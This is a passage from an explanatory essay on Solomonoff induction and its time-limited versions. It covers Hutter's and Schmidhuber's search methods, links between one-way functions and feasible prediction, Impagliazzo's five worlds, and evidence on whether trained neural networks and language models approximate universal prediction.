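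3. The third process gets the remaining 80 percent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a run finishes.

Take any program that provably solves the problem, and let t be its proven time bound for a given input. Hutter's algorithm finishes within

5t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c.

The numbers c and d depend on the program but not on the input. Calculating a time bound is usually much quicker than running the program, so for large inputs the first term dominates.

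Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and researchers know methods that take about n^2.81. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes about n² log n steps. If such a method and a proof of its speed exist, Hutter's algorithm already achieves that speed to within a factor of five, even though nobody has found the method.

The constant c, which covers the time needed to find the proof, is roughly 80 × 2^L × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into 125 letters, and a real proof that one program is equivalent to another would probably be far longer. Yet even for 1,000 bits, c is more than 10^300, while Lloyd's limit for the whole universe is 10^120. Hutter himself calls the constants "tremendous". Because of c, the factor of five applies only to inputs so large that no computer could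 finish processing them.

The algorithm is also relevant to the tradeoff between length and time in Legg's theorem. It is short, because it consists of a fixed routine plus the specification of the problem, and on large enough inputs it is almost as fast as any longer program with a proven time bound. A longer program can save only a limited number of steps, though that number may be more than the universe can perform.

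### Learning in stages

A safe with a six-digit combination has a million possible settings. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most sixty tries.

The same arithmetic applies to programs. If a program has two parts, of a and b bits, a search that has to find both at once takes about 2^(a+b) trials. A search that can find the first part and keep it while looking for the second takes about 2^a + 2^b trials. For two 20-bit parts, this reduces a trillion trials to two million. A 400-bit program is at the limit of what the whole universe could find by blind search, but finding it in twenty stages of 20 bits would take about 21 million trials.

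This works only if the learner can recognise the first part as correct before it has the second. In prediction, the first part alone must reduce the log loss on the data by more than its own length. The periodic table, for example, helped chemists predict the properties of undiscovered elements decades before quantum mechanics explained why the table has its shape. Nobody has measured how large the stages were in physics, but if physicists reached 16,000 bits of natural law in stages of 40 bits, they needed 400 stages and about 4 × 10^14 trials, instead of 2^16,000.

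The learner also needs an efficient way to reuse what it has found. Picking one item from a store of a thousand takes about ten bits, and Schmidhuber notes that useful pieces become harder to find as the store grows.

#### Solomonoff's training sequences

Solomonoff wanted to teach a machine in this way. The abstract of *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (Solomonoff, 1989) describes a machine that starts with a small set of concepts and works through a carefully designed sequence of problems. His later paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, describes how each solution can make the next one easier to find. The machine builds candidate solutions symbol by symbol, and at first every permitted symbol is equally likely. After each success, it compresses all its solutions together and uses the patterns it finds to change the probabilities.

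If reusable pieces halve the length of the code for a future solution, that solution's probability rises to its square root. A probability of 2^(−40) becomes 2^(−20), and the search becomes a million times shorter. Solomonoff acknowledged that spotting such pieces, and the situations where they help, was easy to specify but hard to do quickly.

#### Schmidhuber's ordered problem solver

Schmidhuber built a working system of this kind. It solves a series of tasks with Levin search and permanently stores each successful program. On every new task, it spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and the other half on fresh programs, which can call, copy or edit any stored program.

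He tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so 30 disks take more than a billion. But a short program can produce the shortest solution for any n by calling itself on a smaller stack. Working on this puzzle alone, the system could not solve it for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer.

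Schmidhuber then gave it thirty easier tasks first: writing n 1s followed by n 2s, for n up to 30. It solved these in about a third of a day, using a short program that calls itself. Within a few more days, it found a ten-instruction program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and ran it successfully for up to 30 disks. The program's first three instructions raise the probability of every instruction in the stored solution to the easier tasks. As a result, the new program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11), compared with 4.5 × 10^(−14) for its essential part without that help. This reduced the search from about 44 bits to about 33, which Schmidhuber estimates made it roughly a thousand times faster.

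The experiment shows that stages can work in a real search, but Schmidhuber gave the system a lot of help. He chose a first set of tasks whose solution has a similar structure to the solution of the second set. He also supplied instructions for moving disks and swapping pegs, and made some useful instructions more likely from the start.

Even a well-chosen sequence of tasks doesn't help at every step. The system solved the first five of the easier tasks by repeatedly extending a clumsy program that had no general pattern. On the sixth, it abandoned that program and found the general solution with no help from the earlier solutions.

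#### How much can past data help?

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives a general formula for how much past data can speed up solving tasks whose answers a program can check. If the data share n bits of information with the solution, the largest possible speed-up is a factor of 2^n. The saving in the Hanoi experiment was about 11 bits, and 11 shared bits allow a speed-up of about 2,000 times.

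Their formula also implies that if the source of the data and the tasks has a k-bit description, learning can speed up the search by a factor of at most 2^k. For k = 1,000, this limit is too high to matter much to a real learner. They conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex. A searcher with enough time could find a simple source without any data, so the data save it less work. The conclusion therefore need not conflict with the usual preference for simplicity.

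Achille and Soatto add that a system with unlimited time would not need to learn how to solve such tasks, because it could try every answer. They therefore recommend measuring intelligence by success per unit of time, not by accuracy alone.

### When are there no stages?

Schmidhuber's system depends on someone to supply the sequence of tasks. If it receives a single hard task, nothing prompts it to store partial results before it has solved the whole task. A badly chosen sequence can also take longer to solve than the final task alone.

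Solving one problem also doesn't help with most other possible problems, because two long strings picked at random share almost no information. Schmidhuber replies, as with the no-free-lunch theorems, that the problems people want to solve are not random. Teachers choose exercises with related solutions, and engineers usually try to improve a design that already works.

For some single problems, a partly correct answer predicts no better than chance. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a lamp lights when an odd number of the switches in some hidden group are on. There are 2^100 possible groups. Someone who knows all but one of the switches in the group, and sees random settings of the panel, will still predict the lamp correctly only half the time.

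Algebra provides a shortcut here. Each observation of the panel gives one equation about the hidden group, and a computer can solve a hundred or so such equations in about a million steps. So a problem without stages is hard for a learner that improves one piece at a time, but not necessarily for other methods. Cipher designers try to create problems that have neither stages nor shortcuts.

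## Are there simple patterns that no fast learner can find?

Such patterns probably exist, and modern cryptography depends on them. Many ciphers rely on a generator, a short program that turns a secret key into a long string of bits that look like coin flips. Suppose the key has 256 bits, the generator's program takes 2,000 bits, and the output is a billion bits long. The program and key together describe the whole output in about 2,256 bits, so M makes at most about 2,256 wrong guesses on it. If the generator is secure, a learner with a realistic amount of computing time will get about half of the billion bits wrong.

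A real learner is limited here by computation rather than data. For someone who knows the generator's program, each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 300 bits the chance that any wrong key still fits is below one in ten trillion. M has to find the program as well as the key, so it predicts at chance level for roughly the first 2,250 bits, while the fair-coin hypothesis still has more weight than the right program. After that, it hardly ever errs. A real learner trying all 2^256 keys at a trillion per second would need more than 10^57 years, and nobody has published a feasible shortcut for the best ciphers.

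Learners also fail to predict Putnam's diagonal sequences, but a learner with more time can predict them. A secure generator's output is unpredictable even to learners that have far more time than the generator uses. A laptop can produce a billion bits of this output in seconds, and a data centre that analysed them for a year would still predict the next bit no better than chance.

### What makes a generator secure?

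Cryptographers define security through tests. A test is a program that receives a string, either the generator's output for a random key or real coin flips, and outputs yes or no. The generator is pseudorandom if every fast test outputs yes with nearly the same probability in both cases. "Fast" means in time polynomial in the key's length. "Nearly the same" means the difference in probability shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that length. Strictly, the definition applies to a family of generators with increasingly long keys, so it doesn't determine whether a 256-bit key is long enough.

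A generator passes all fast tests exactly when no fast learner can predict its output noticeably better than chance. A learner that guessed 51 percent of the bits correctly could serve as a test, because it would guess about 510,000 of a million bits correctly on the generator's output, but about 500,000, give or take 500, on coin flips.

In the other direction, suppose a test accepts 60 percent of the generator's million-bit strings and 50 percent of coin-flip strings. Consider strings that begin with some of the generator's bits and continue with coin flips. As the generator's share grows from nothing to the whole string, the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 60 percent. At some point, replacing one more coin flip with the generator's bit must raise the rate by at least one in ten million. The test is therefore more likely to accept a string when that bit matches the generator's, and a learner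 can use this to guess the bit slightly better than chance.

Secure generators are closely related to one-way functions, which are fast to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Every secure generator provides a one-way function, such as the function that turns a 256-bit key into the first 512 bits of output. A fast method for recovering keys could be used to distinguish the output from coin flips, because at most one in 2^256 of all 512-bit strings can be produced from a key. It is much harder to prove the converse, that any one-way function can be used to build a secure generator, which Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed in 1999.

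*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) lists other candidate one-way functions based on discrete logarithms and on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large quantum computer could invert the functions based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is. It reads its input as a short program followed by data, runs the program on the data and outputs the result.

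### When is extrapolation feasible?

In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin connected one-way functions with Solomonoff's problem. Suppose a fast program reads coin flips and prints a sequence. A learner extrapolates the sequence if, given its beginning, the learner produces continuations with nearly the same probabilities as the program would. Universal extrapolation is feasible if a fast learner can do this for every such program. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that universal extrapolation is feasible exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

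One direction follows from the example above. If one-way functions exist, so do secure generators, and no fast learner can extrapolate the output of a program that reads a random key and runs such a generator on it.

Conversely, suppose that fast algorithms can invert every fast function. The program is a function from coin flips to output, so the learner can find coin flips that would have produced the data so far, run the program on those flips and read off what comes next.

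The learner needs to choose almost uniformly among the sets of coin flips that fit the data. An inverter that returns just any fitting set might always return one that leads to a 1, even if three quarters of them lead to a 0. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that if fast algorithms can invert every fast function, they can also choose almost uniformly among all the inputs that fit. The learner then predicts a 0 three quarters of the time, as Bayes' rule requires, without calculating the weight of any hypothesis.

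The learner also doesn't need to know which program produced the data. It can predict as if the data came from a universal machine that reads coin flips as its program and runs for at most t steps. Let Q_t(x) be the probability that this machine prints x. Q_t is a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior, and it dominates every source that runs fast enough, for the same reason that M does.

Impagliazzo and Levin only outlined their algorithm. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) worked out the details and showed how much it can learn. In one of the paper's settings, Alice and Bob exchange messages that depend on a shared s-bit secret, and Eve, who sees only the messages, tries to imitate Bob's next one. If one-way functions don't exist, Eve can do this after a number of messages proportional to s/(ε²δ), where ε is the error she can tolerate in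 the probabilities and δ is her chance of failure. An earlier method by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed about s/(ε⁴δ²) messages and required Eve to know the programs Alice and Bob were using. For a 256-bit secret, with ε and δ both at 0.1 and constant factors ignored, Eve needs 256,000 messages instead of 256 million.

Hirahara and Nanashima also proved that several learning tasks that seem to differ in difficulty are either all feasible or all infeasible. One of them is to guess the outputs of a typical small circuit slightly better than chance, when the learner can choose which inputs to ask about. If one-way functions exist, no fast learner can do even this.

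These results apply to typical cases. Eve succeeds if a fast program chose the secret at random, but she could still fail on a source with specially selected data built into it.

### Measuring description length is just as hard

Liu and Pass found that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded description length is hard to compute for random strings. Hard here means that every fast algorithm gets the length wrong for at least a small fraction of n-bit strings, such as one in n³. The time limit can be any fixed power of n, or even slightly more than n steps. Soviet researchers were studying this problem in the 1960s as one that might require exhaustive search.

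An algorithm that could correctly tell whether any string has a short, fast description would break any pseudorandom generator, because it could distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. A million bits generated from the 256-bit key have a fast description of about 2,256 bits, while a million coin flips almost certainly need close to a million bits.

An algorithm can be right about almost all million-bit strings and still be wrong about all of the generator's outputs, because only 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 strings are outputs. To avoid this problem in their proof, Liu and Pass use a generator whose outputs are only slightly longer than its keys. Suppose each 1,000-bit key gives a different 1,010-bit output, ignoring the length of the generator's program. About one string in a thousand is then an output, so an algorithm that is wrong about one string in a million is wrong about at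 most about one output in a thousand.

The proof of the other direction uses a function that takes a number ℓ and an ℓ-bit program, runs the program for the permitted time, and outputs ℓ and what the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find the description length of x by trying to invert it on (ℓ, x) for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until an attempt succeeded.

The length of a string's shortest description is easy to estimate roughly, since most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Always answering "1,000 bits" for 1,000-bit strings is right to within about ten bits at least 99.9 percent of the time. But if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can do much better than this at recognising the rare strings with much shorter descriptions.

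### Solomonoff induction with a time limit

In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) showed, under a stronger assumption, that extrapolation is possible for all fast sources, not just typical ones. A source here is any program of at most s bits that prints a sequence of blocks within t steps, with or without coin flips. At all but a fraction δ of the positions, the learner must predict the next block so that the probability it gives any event is within ε of the source's.

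The assumption here is that a fast algorithm can estimate the description length of every string x. The estimate must be at least K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and at most the time-bounded description length plus a small multiple of the logarithm of x's length. Both limits are almost always high for coin flips and low for a pseudorandom generator's output, so the algorithm could tell the two apart and would break every such generator. Because one-way functions can be used to build generators that no fast algorithm breaks, the assumption can hold only if one-way functions don't exist.

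This estimate exists exactly when some fast algorithm can compute time-bounded description lengths for most strings and output "don't know" for the rest. In Liu and Pass's theorem, the algorithm may give wrong answers without flagging them. Nobody has shown how to convert the second kind of algorithm into the first, so covering every source needs the stronger assumption that the first kind exists.

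#### Computational depth

The simplest method would be to extrapolate the time-limited universal machine from all the data so far. According to Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey published in October 2026, the known way to do this takes time exponential in the data's computational depth, which is

−log₂ Q_t(x) − K(x).

Roughly, the depth of x is the length of its shortest fast description minus the length of its shortest description of any speed. The generator's output is not deep, because its short description is also fast. The first 1,000-bit string that no shorter program prints within a billion steps is deep. A program of perhaps 200 bits could find it by running every program shorter than 1,000 bits for a billion steps, but this would take an impossibly long time. Any fast description needs about 1,000 bits, so the string's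 depth is about 800.

Methods that work on typical data can still fail on deep strings. Suppose a method fails on outputs with a total probability of 2^(−k). A slow program could check every possible output and list the failures. A code that covers only those failures would then describe each one in about k fewer bits than its probability would normally require, so every failure is at least about k bits deep. To handle all data of depth k, the method has to reduce its failure probability below 2^(−k), which takes time that grows roughly like 2^k.

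A fixed fast process almost never produces deep strings by chance. The probability that its output has depth above k is at most about t × 2^(−k). But an s-bit source may have a deep string built into its program, and then its output can have depth close to s. For the 1,000-bit string above, the simplest method could take 2^800 steps.

#### Old data as advice

Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this problem by dividing the sequence into long segments, each containing many blocks. Everything before the current segment serves as advice, and the part of the current segment seen so far serves as context. The universal machine reads the advice from a separate tape, so it doesn't count toward the program's length, and reads coin flips as its program. The learner samples a program whose output begins with the context and uses the next block it prints as the prediction.

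The programs can look things up in the advice but don't have to reproduce it. Once the deep string has appeared in an earlier segment, a program can copy it from there, so its depth no longer adds to the computation needed for later predictions.

The same happens with any source. The depth of the whole sequence is very probably at most about s bits. By a chain rule, the depths of the segments, each measured with the earlier ones as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole plus a small multiple of log t for each segment. With enough segments, the average depth is about log t, and a search that takes 2^(log t) steps takes only t steps. Some segments are deeper, but at most a fraction δ of them exceed the average by a factor of 1/δ, and the learner can give up on those.

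If everything became advice, the context would be empty and the learner would have no reason to prefer programs that had predicted well. Each new segment is a partial fresh start, because programs that use the advice badly regain their original weight. This costs about log t bits of extra log loss per segment, so the segments must be long enough to make the cost per block small. With t at about a billion steps, so that log₂ t is 30, and with ε and δ both at 0.1, a segment needs about 30,000 blocks. For a 1,000-bit source, 33 such segments are enough. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

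The proof of the chain rule needs the assumption about estimating description length. Without a time limit, the description length of a pair of strings is about that of the first plus that of the second given the first. This can fail when the descriptions must be fast programs. Suppose one string contains two random 1,000-bit primes and the other is their product. Describing the primes takes about 2,000 bits, and a fast program can then multiply them to get the product. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits. A slow program can then factor it, but if factoring is infeasible, a fast program needs about 1,000 more bits to specify one of the primes. The total in this order is about 3,000 bits, although the pair can be described in about 2,000.

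#### How much data does it need?

With no time limit, Solomonoff induction needs about s/(ε²δ) blocks, because its total expected divergence from the true probabilities is at most about s bits.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove two versions of their result. One needs no more data than the unlimited method, up to a constant factor, but its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, and it must know the length of the sequence in advance. The other runs in a fixed power of t whatever the values of ε and δ, but needs far more data. For 8-bit blocks, a 1,000-bit source, and ε = δ = 0.1, the formulas give these figures without constant and logarithmic factors:

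| Method | Running time | Blocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | Unlimited | 110,000 |
| Solomonoff induction | Unlimited | 1 million |
| First fast version | t to a power of about 1/δ | 1 million |
| Second fast version | A fixed power of t | 6 × 10^15 |

At δ = 0.1, the first version could take t^10 steps, which is 10^90 if t is a billion. It is an open problem whether one method can combine the smaller amount of data with the shorter running time. So even under a very favourable assumption, the theorem does not provide a practical way to predict.

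### What can a fast learner do without such assumptions?

Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a predictor that needs no unproved assumption. For predicting single bits with a fixed tolerance for error, it succeeds on every family of sequences on which some fast predictor succeeds. They also describe those families exactly in terms of compression.

Suppose we cut the generator's billion bits into ten-bit pieces and describe each piece with a fast program that can read all the earlier pieces. If the generator is secure, a typical piece still takes about ten bits to describe, and including the key in the program would take 256. Describing every piece this way takes about a billion bits in total, even though the whole output can be described in 2,256. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that fast prediction is possible exactly when describing a sequence piece by piece takes hardly more bits than its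 entropy, which is the average number of bits needed by a code designed for the source. A simple pattern that no fast learner can find is one that shortens the description of the whole sequence without shortening the description of the next piece.

They acknowledge that their predictor may be too slow for practical use. Like Levin's search, it is guaranteed to do as well as the best fast method, but the guarantee doesn't show how good that method is.

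#### Learning labels without predicting the inputs

Fast learners can do more if they only have to label the data. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives a series of inputs and guesses a yes-or-no label for each one. The inputs come from an unknown process and may depend on one another in complicated ways, but the paper assumes that some program can generate them in polynomial time. It also assumes that the labels follow a fixed rule, chosen in advance from a known class.

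The class must have a small VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "yes if the number is above some cutoff" has VC dimension 1. These rules can label a single number either way, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

Even this simple class is impossible to learn if an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary can always pick a number between the largest one labeled "no" so far and the smallest one labeled "yes", and the learner has no information about its label. Voitovych and colleagues show that an adversary limited to polynomial time can't keep doing this indefinitely.

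Their learner draws complete imaginary input sequences from a time-limited universal distribution like Q_t. It uses them to make a finite list of rules that represents the whole class well on likely inputs. It then predicts with rules chosen at random from the list, and reduces a rule's weight whenever it is wrong.

The method works because it never has to continue the real data. The learner can easily draw a complete sequence from the universal distribution by running a random program, but if one-way functions exist, drawing a continuation of a given beginning is infeasible. The learner avoids this problem by not predicting the inputs, much as online algorithmic probability does.

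For T inputs, VC dimension d and a process with a k-bit fast description, the expected number of errors is at most a constant times

d log T + d × 2^(k + 2 log k).

The first term is roughly what a learner would need if the inputs were independent. The second doesn't grow with T, but it is exponential in k. For d = 1 and k = 20, it is about 400 million, which is negligible over a trillion predictions but too large for the result to be useful over a million. A version whose running time is exponential in T replaces the second term with one proportional to d × k.

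The result doesn't threaten cryptography because the running time is polynomial in T^d, even with a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit any given labels. Suppose a secret 256-bit key determines the labelling rule. The class then has 2^256 rules, and its VC dimension can be as high as 256. At that dimension, the bound for a thousand inputs would allow about 1,000^256 = 10^768 steps.

Voitovych and colleagues prove that without the assumption that the true rule belongs to the class, a learner that can only draw complete sequences may keep making errors at a constant rate, even with the cutoff rules. A learner that can also draw continuations needs only polynomial time and doesn't need that assumption. They also show how to draw continuations for some physical models, including systems whose next state is a fixed linear function of the present one plus random noise.

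### What remains unproved?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. But P could differ from NP even if one-way functions, and the secure cryptography that relies on them, didn't exist. The hard cases might be rare, or there might be no practical way to generate them together with their answers.

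Impagliazzo named the possible worlds in 1995. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that we still don't know which one we live in.

| World | Problems with checkable answers | One-way functions | Fast universal extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Always easy | None | For every fast source |
| Heuristica | Sometimes hard, but easy in typical cases | None | For every fast source |
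| Pessiland | Hard in typical cases | None | For typical sources, and perhaps not for all |
| Minicrypt and Cryptomania | Hard in typical cases | Exist | Infeasible |

(Unlike Minicrypt, Cryptomania has public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key.) The entry for Heuristica comes from the 2025 result, because Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that description length is easy to estimate in that world. Impagliazzo chose the name Pessiland because people there would have neither fast algorithms nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" instead, since learning would be easy.

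Most cryptographers expect that one-way functions exist. The evidence is mainly that many people have tried and failed to invert the leading candidates. If one-way functions do exist, no fast learner can match Solomonoff induction on all sources that are simple and fast. Nobody knows yet whether a fast way to estimate description length would also make problems with checkable answers easy in typical cases.

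### Are natural data hard in this way?

Universal extrapolation has to work for every short program, so one secure generator rules it out. But the existence of that generator doesn't show how often nature produces similar sequences. Cipher designers deliberately remove every regularity that a predictor with partial understanding could exploit. Nobody has done this to weather records or novels, and crude rules already predict them better than chance.

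Goldberg and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning. The hardness results concern learners that must succeed on unrestricted circuits or on all fast sources, whereas practical systems use regularities in the particular data they are given. Some restricted classes are provably easy to learn. For example, if a rule adds up weighted yes-or-no features and compares the total with a threshold, linear programming, a fast standard method, can find weights that fit the examples. A modest number of examples is then enough to make accurate predictions on new ones.

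Some real data contain cryptographic patterns. Much internet traffic is encrypted, and a learner without the keys can do no better than treat it as coin flips, which gives a log loss of one bit per bit of traffic. Physics could contain such patterns too. If a short program generates all quantum events, as Schmidhuber suggested, and it works like a secure generator, M would eventually predict every event, but no fast learner could.

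A learner that can't predict every detail may still be able to predict the features that matter to it. The motions of molecules in a box of gas may be as unpredictable in practice as a cipher's output, even if the laws and the starting state are simple. A fast learner can still predict the pressure, because it depends on averages over a huge number of molecules.

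## Do trained neural networks approximate it?

Present evidence suggests that trained neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction only in a limited sense. They learn by reducing log loss, the quantity that M's regret bound limits, and a network trained on varied data can pick up new patterns from a few thousand symbols. But networks fail to learn some patterns that short, fast programs generate, and nobody has shown that they favour short programs in general.

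A neural network calculates its predictions from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network data, measures the log loss of its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Language models are networks trained this way to predict the next piece of a text.

### From predictions to compressed files

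Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, can use any predictor to compress data into a file at most about two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss on that data. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the next symbol, keeps the part for the symbol that actually occurs, and repeats the process on that part.

Suppose the predictor assigns probability 3/4 to the first digit being 0, and 2/3 to the next digit being 0 after that. If the data are 00, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 3/4, then to between 0 and 1/2. Every binary fraction whose first digit after the point is 0 lies in that final interval, so the encoder can write a single 0. The total log loss is 0.415 + 0.585 = 1 bit, which equals the length of the code. A decoder with the same predictor can reconstruct the intervals and recover the data.

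A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If adding an A to a file would make its compressed version one bit longer than adding a B would, we can treat B as twice as likely to come next.

### What would a perfectly trained network predict?

Suppose half the training sequences alternate 0101… and the other half are coin flips. Of the training sequences that begin 01010101, about 99.8 percent continue with a 0. A network minimises its average log loss by assigning 0 exactly that probability, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives. The weights stay fixed while the network reads a new sequence, so it can adapt only through how its calculations use the earlier symbols. Researchers call this in-context learning.

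Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result that if each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some prior, the Bayesian mixture of those sources under that prior has the lowest possible average loss. Any other predictor's average loss is higher by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture.

The prior here is the mix of sources in the training data. For a language model, the sources are the people and machines that wrote the text, and their weights need not halve with each extra bit of program length, the way program weights do in M. So even perfect training on human text would produce the ideal predictor for human text, not M.

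### Large weights from a short program

A training program of a few thousand lines can produce a network with billions of weights. The information in the weights comes from the data and the computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. Its weights take megabytes to store, but the rules and the training program are a short description of them. Recovering the weights from that description would require repeating thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

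Prequential coding uses the losses during training to measure the description length of the data. A sender and a receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained network. The sender compresses the first batch of data with that network. Both then train their copies on the batch, and the sender compresses the next batch with the improved network. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network, although the sender never sent any weights. The data therefore have a description about as long as the training program plus the sum of all the losses.

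Suppose a network with 100 million 16-bit weights trains on a billion pieces of text. Its loss averages 4.3 bits per piece over the run and is 4.0 bits at the end. Sending the data using the network's predictions as it trains takes 4.3 billion bits, but would take only 4.0 billion if the receiver already had the final network. The difference of 300 million bits is an estimate of how much the network has learned, and is less than a fifth of the 1.6 billion bits that the weights occupy.

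Finzi and colleagues warn that subtracting the two totals is a heuristic. Each total is only an upper limit on a description length, and the rule that justifies the subtraction can fail when computing time is limited. They also use a stricter method, in which a second network trains on data generated by the first, and the sender uses bits only for the differences between the two networks' predictions. The stricter estimate is usually several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

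The network in training is a computable predictor, so the regret bound applies to it. M's total loss on the same data would be at most the sum of the network's losses plus the length of the training program. The bound does not limit how much better M could be.

### Can a language model compress pictures and sound?

If language models have learned something like a universal prior, they should do well on data unlike their training text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this on models including Chinchilla (2022) and Llama 2 (2023), using a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, small grey patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, so a model had to pick up the patterns of each piece while reading it. Among conventional compressors, LZMA2, the method used in the program 7-Zip, did best on all three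 kinds of data when it could read each file whole.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |

The percentages, taken from the paper's table of results, are the compressed size as a share of the original. The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. The percentages in the table don't include the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 billion bytes, and counting them raises every figure to about 14,000 percent.

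The text result is the least surprising, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The image and speech results are better evidence that a model trained mainly on text can adapt to other data. The small network more than doubled the size of the image and speech files, which suggests that this ability comes from size and varied training, not from the network type alone.

A later test found much less transfer. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) repeated the method with Llama 2 on speech, music, birdsong and sound effects. FLAC, the standard lossless audio format, compressed every dataset better than Llama 2 did at both 16 bits per sample (CD quality) and 24 bits. At 8 bits, Llama 2 did better on only two datasets, neither of them the speech recordings that Delétang and colleagues had used.

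Networks trained on audio did better. Their compression ratios (original file size divided by compressed size) were on average 217 percent higher than FLAC's at 8 bits and 18 percent higher at 16 bits, but 9 percent lower at 24 bits. Long and colleagues suggest that the lowest bits of 24-bit audio are mostly noise, which FLAC may already encode almost as well as possible. The networks are also far slower than FLAC. For sound, training on audio helped much more than any general skill learned from text.

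### Training on random programs

A more direct approach is to choose training data whose ideal predictor is M. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine, limiting their length, running time and output, and trained networks to predict what the programs printed. The probability of each output is a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior. They prove that a network with enough capacity, trained perfectly on unlimited data, would converge to this prior, and that raising the limits would bring the prior closer to M. They call the assumptions about capacity and training unrealistic.

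Most random programs print nothing interesting. Choosing their symbols with unequal probabilities saved computing time by raising the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Under mild conditions, the resulting distribution over sequences is still a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. The choice therefore also changes which sequences the network learns to assign high probability.

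The networks' clearest success came on an easier class of data, in which the probabilities for the next bit depend on a limited number of preceding bits, and that number varies with the context. For this class, a fast algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest networks matched it on 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits. These networks included transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time.

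Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact answer to compare the networks with on the random programs. They found that larger networks predicted better and that large transformers carried some of their skill over to other tasks. This shows that networks can learn useful things from such data, but it doesn't show how close their predictions are to M's.

#### A small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng examine how much of the ideal's guarantee still holds if training is slightly imperfect. Suppose a particular opening has a one-in-a-billion probability under the ideal mixture. A network matches the ideal everywhere except after this opening, where it gives probability one half to each of the next million bits. This adds at most a million bits of loss to one sequence in a billion, so the average loss rises by at most a thousandth of a bit.

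Suppose a source always starts with that opening and then continues in a fixed pattern, and its prior weight is also about one in a billion. The ideal predictor makes at most about 30 wrong guesses on it, while the network makes no useful prediction for a million bits.

If a network's average loss is η bits above the ideal, its total squared error on a source μ can reach about η × 2^K(μ), ignoring constant factors. Li and Teng prove that errors this large are possible for infinitely many sources. But the extra error is only about η when averaged over sources in their training proportions. If no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most about log C + Cη.

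A low training loss is therefore good evidence that a network predicts ordinary data well, but weak evidence that it predicts rare data well. M's regret bound holds for each source separately, while a network can have a nearly perfect average loss without any such bound. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add artificial examples of important tasks that are rare in the training data.

### Do networks start with a preference for simplicity?

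Networks may favour simple patterns even before training. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's weights at random and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. Such a function can be written as a string of its outputs. With seven yes-or-no inputs, for instance, there are 128 possible combinations, so the string has 128 bits. The probability of getting a given function was roughly 2^(−L), where L is a measure of the string's complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Lempel–Ziv methods, such as gzip, shorten a file by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones.

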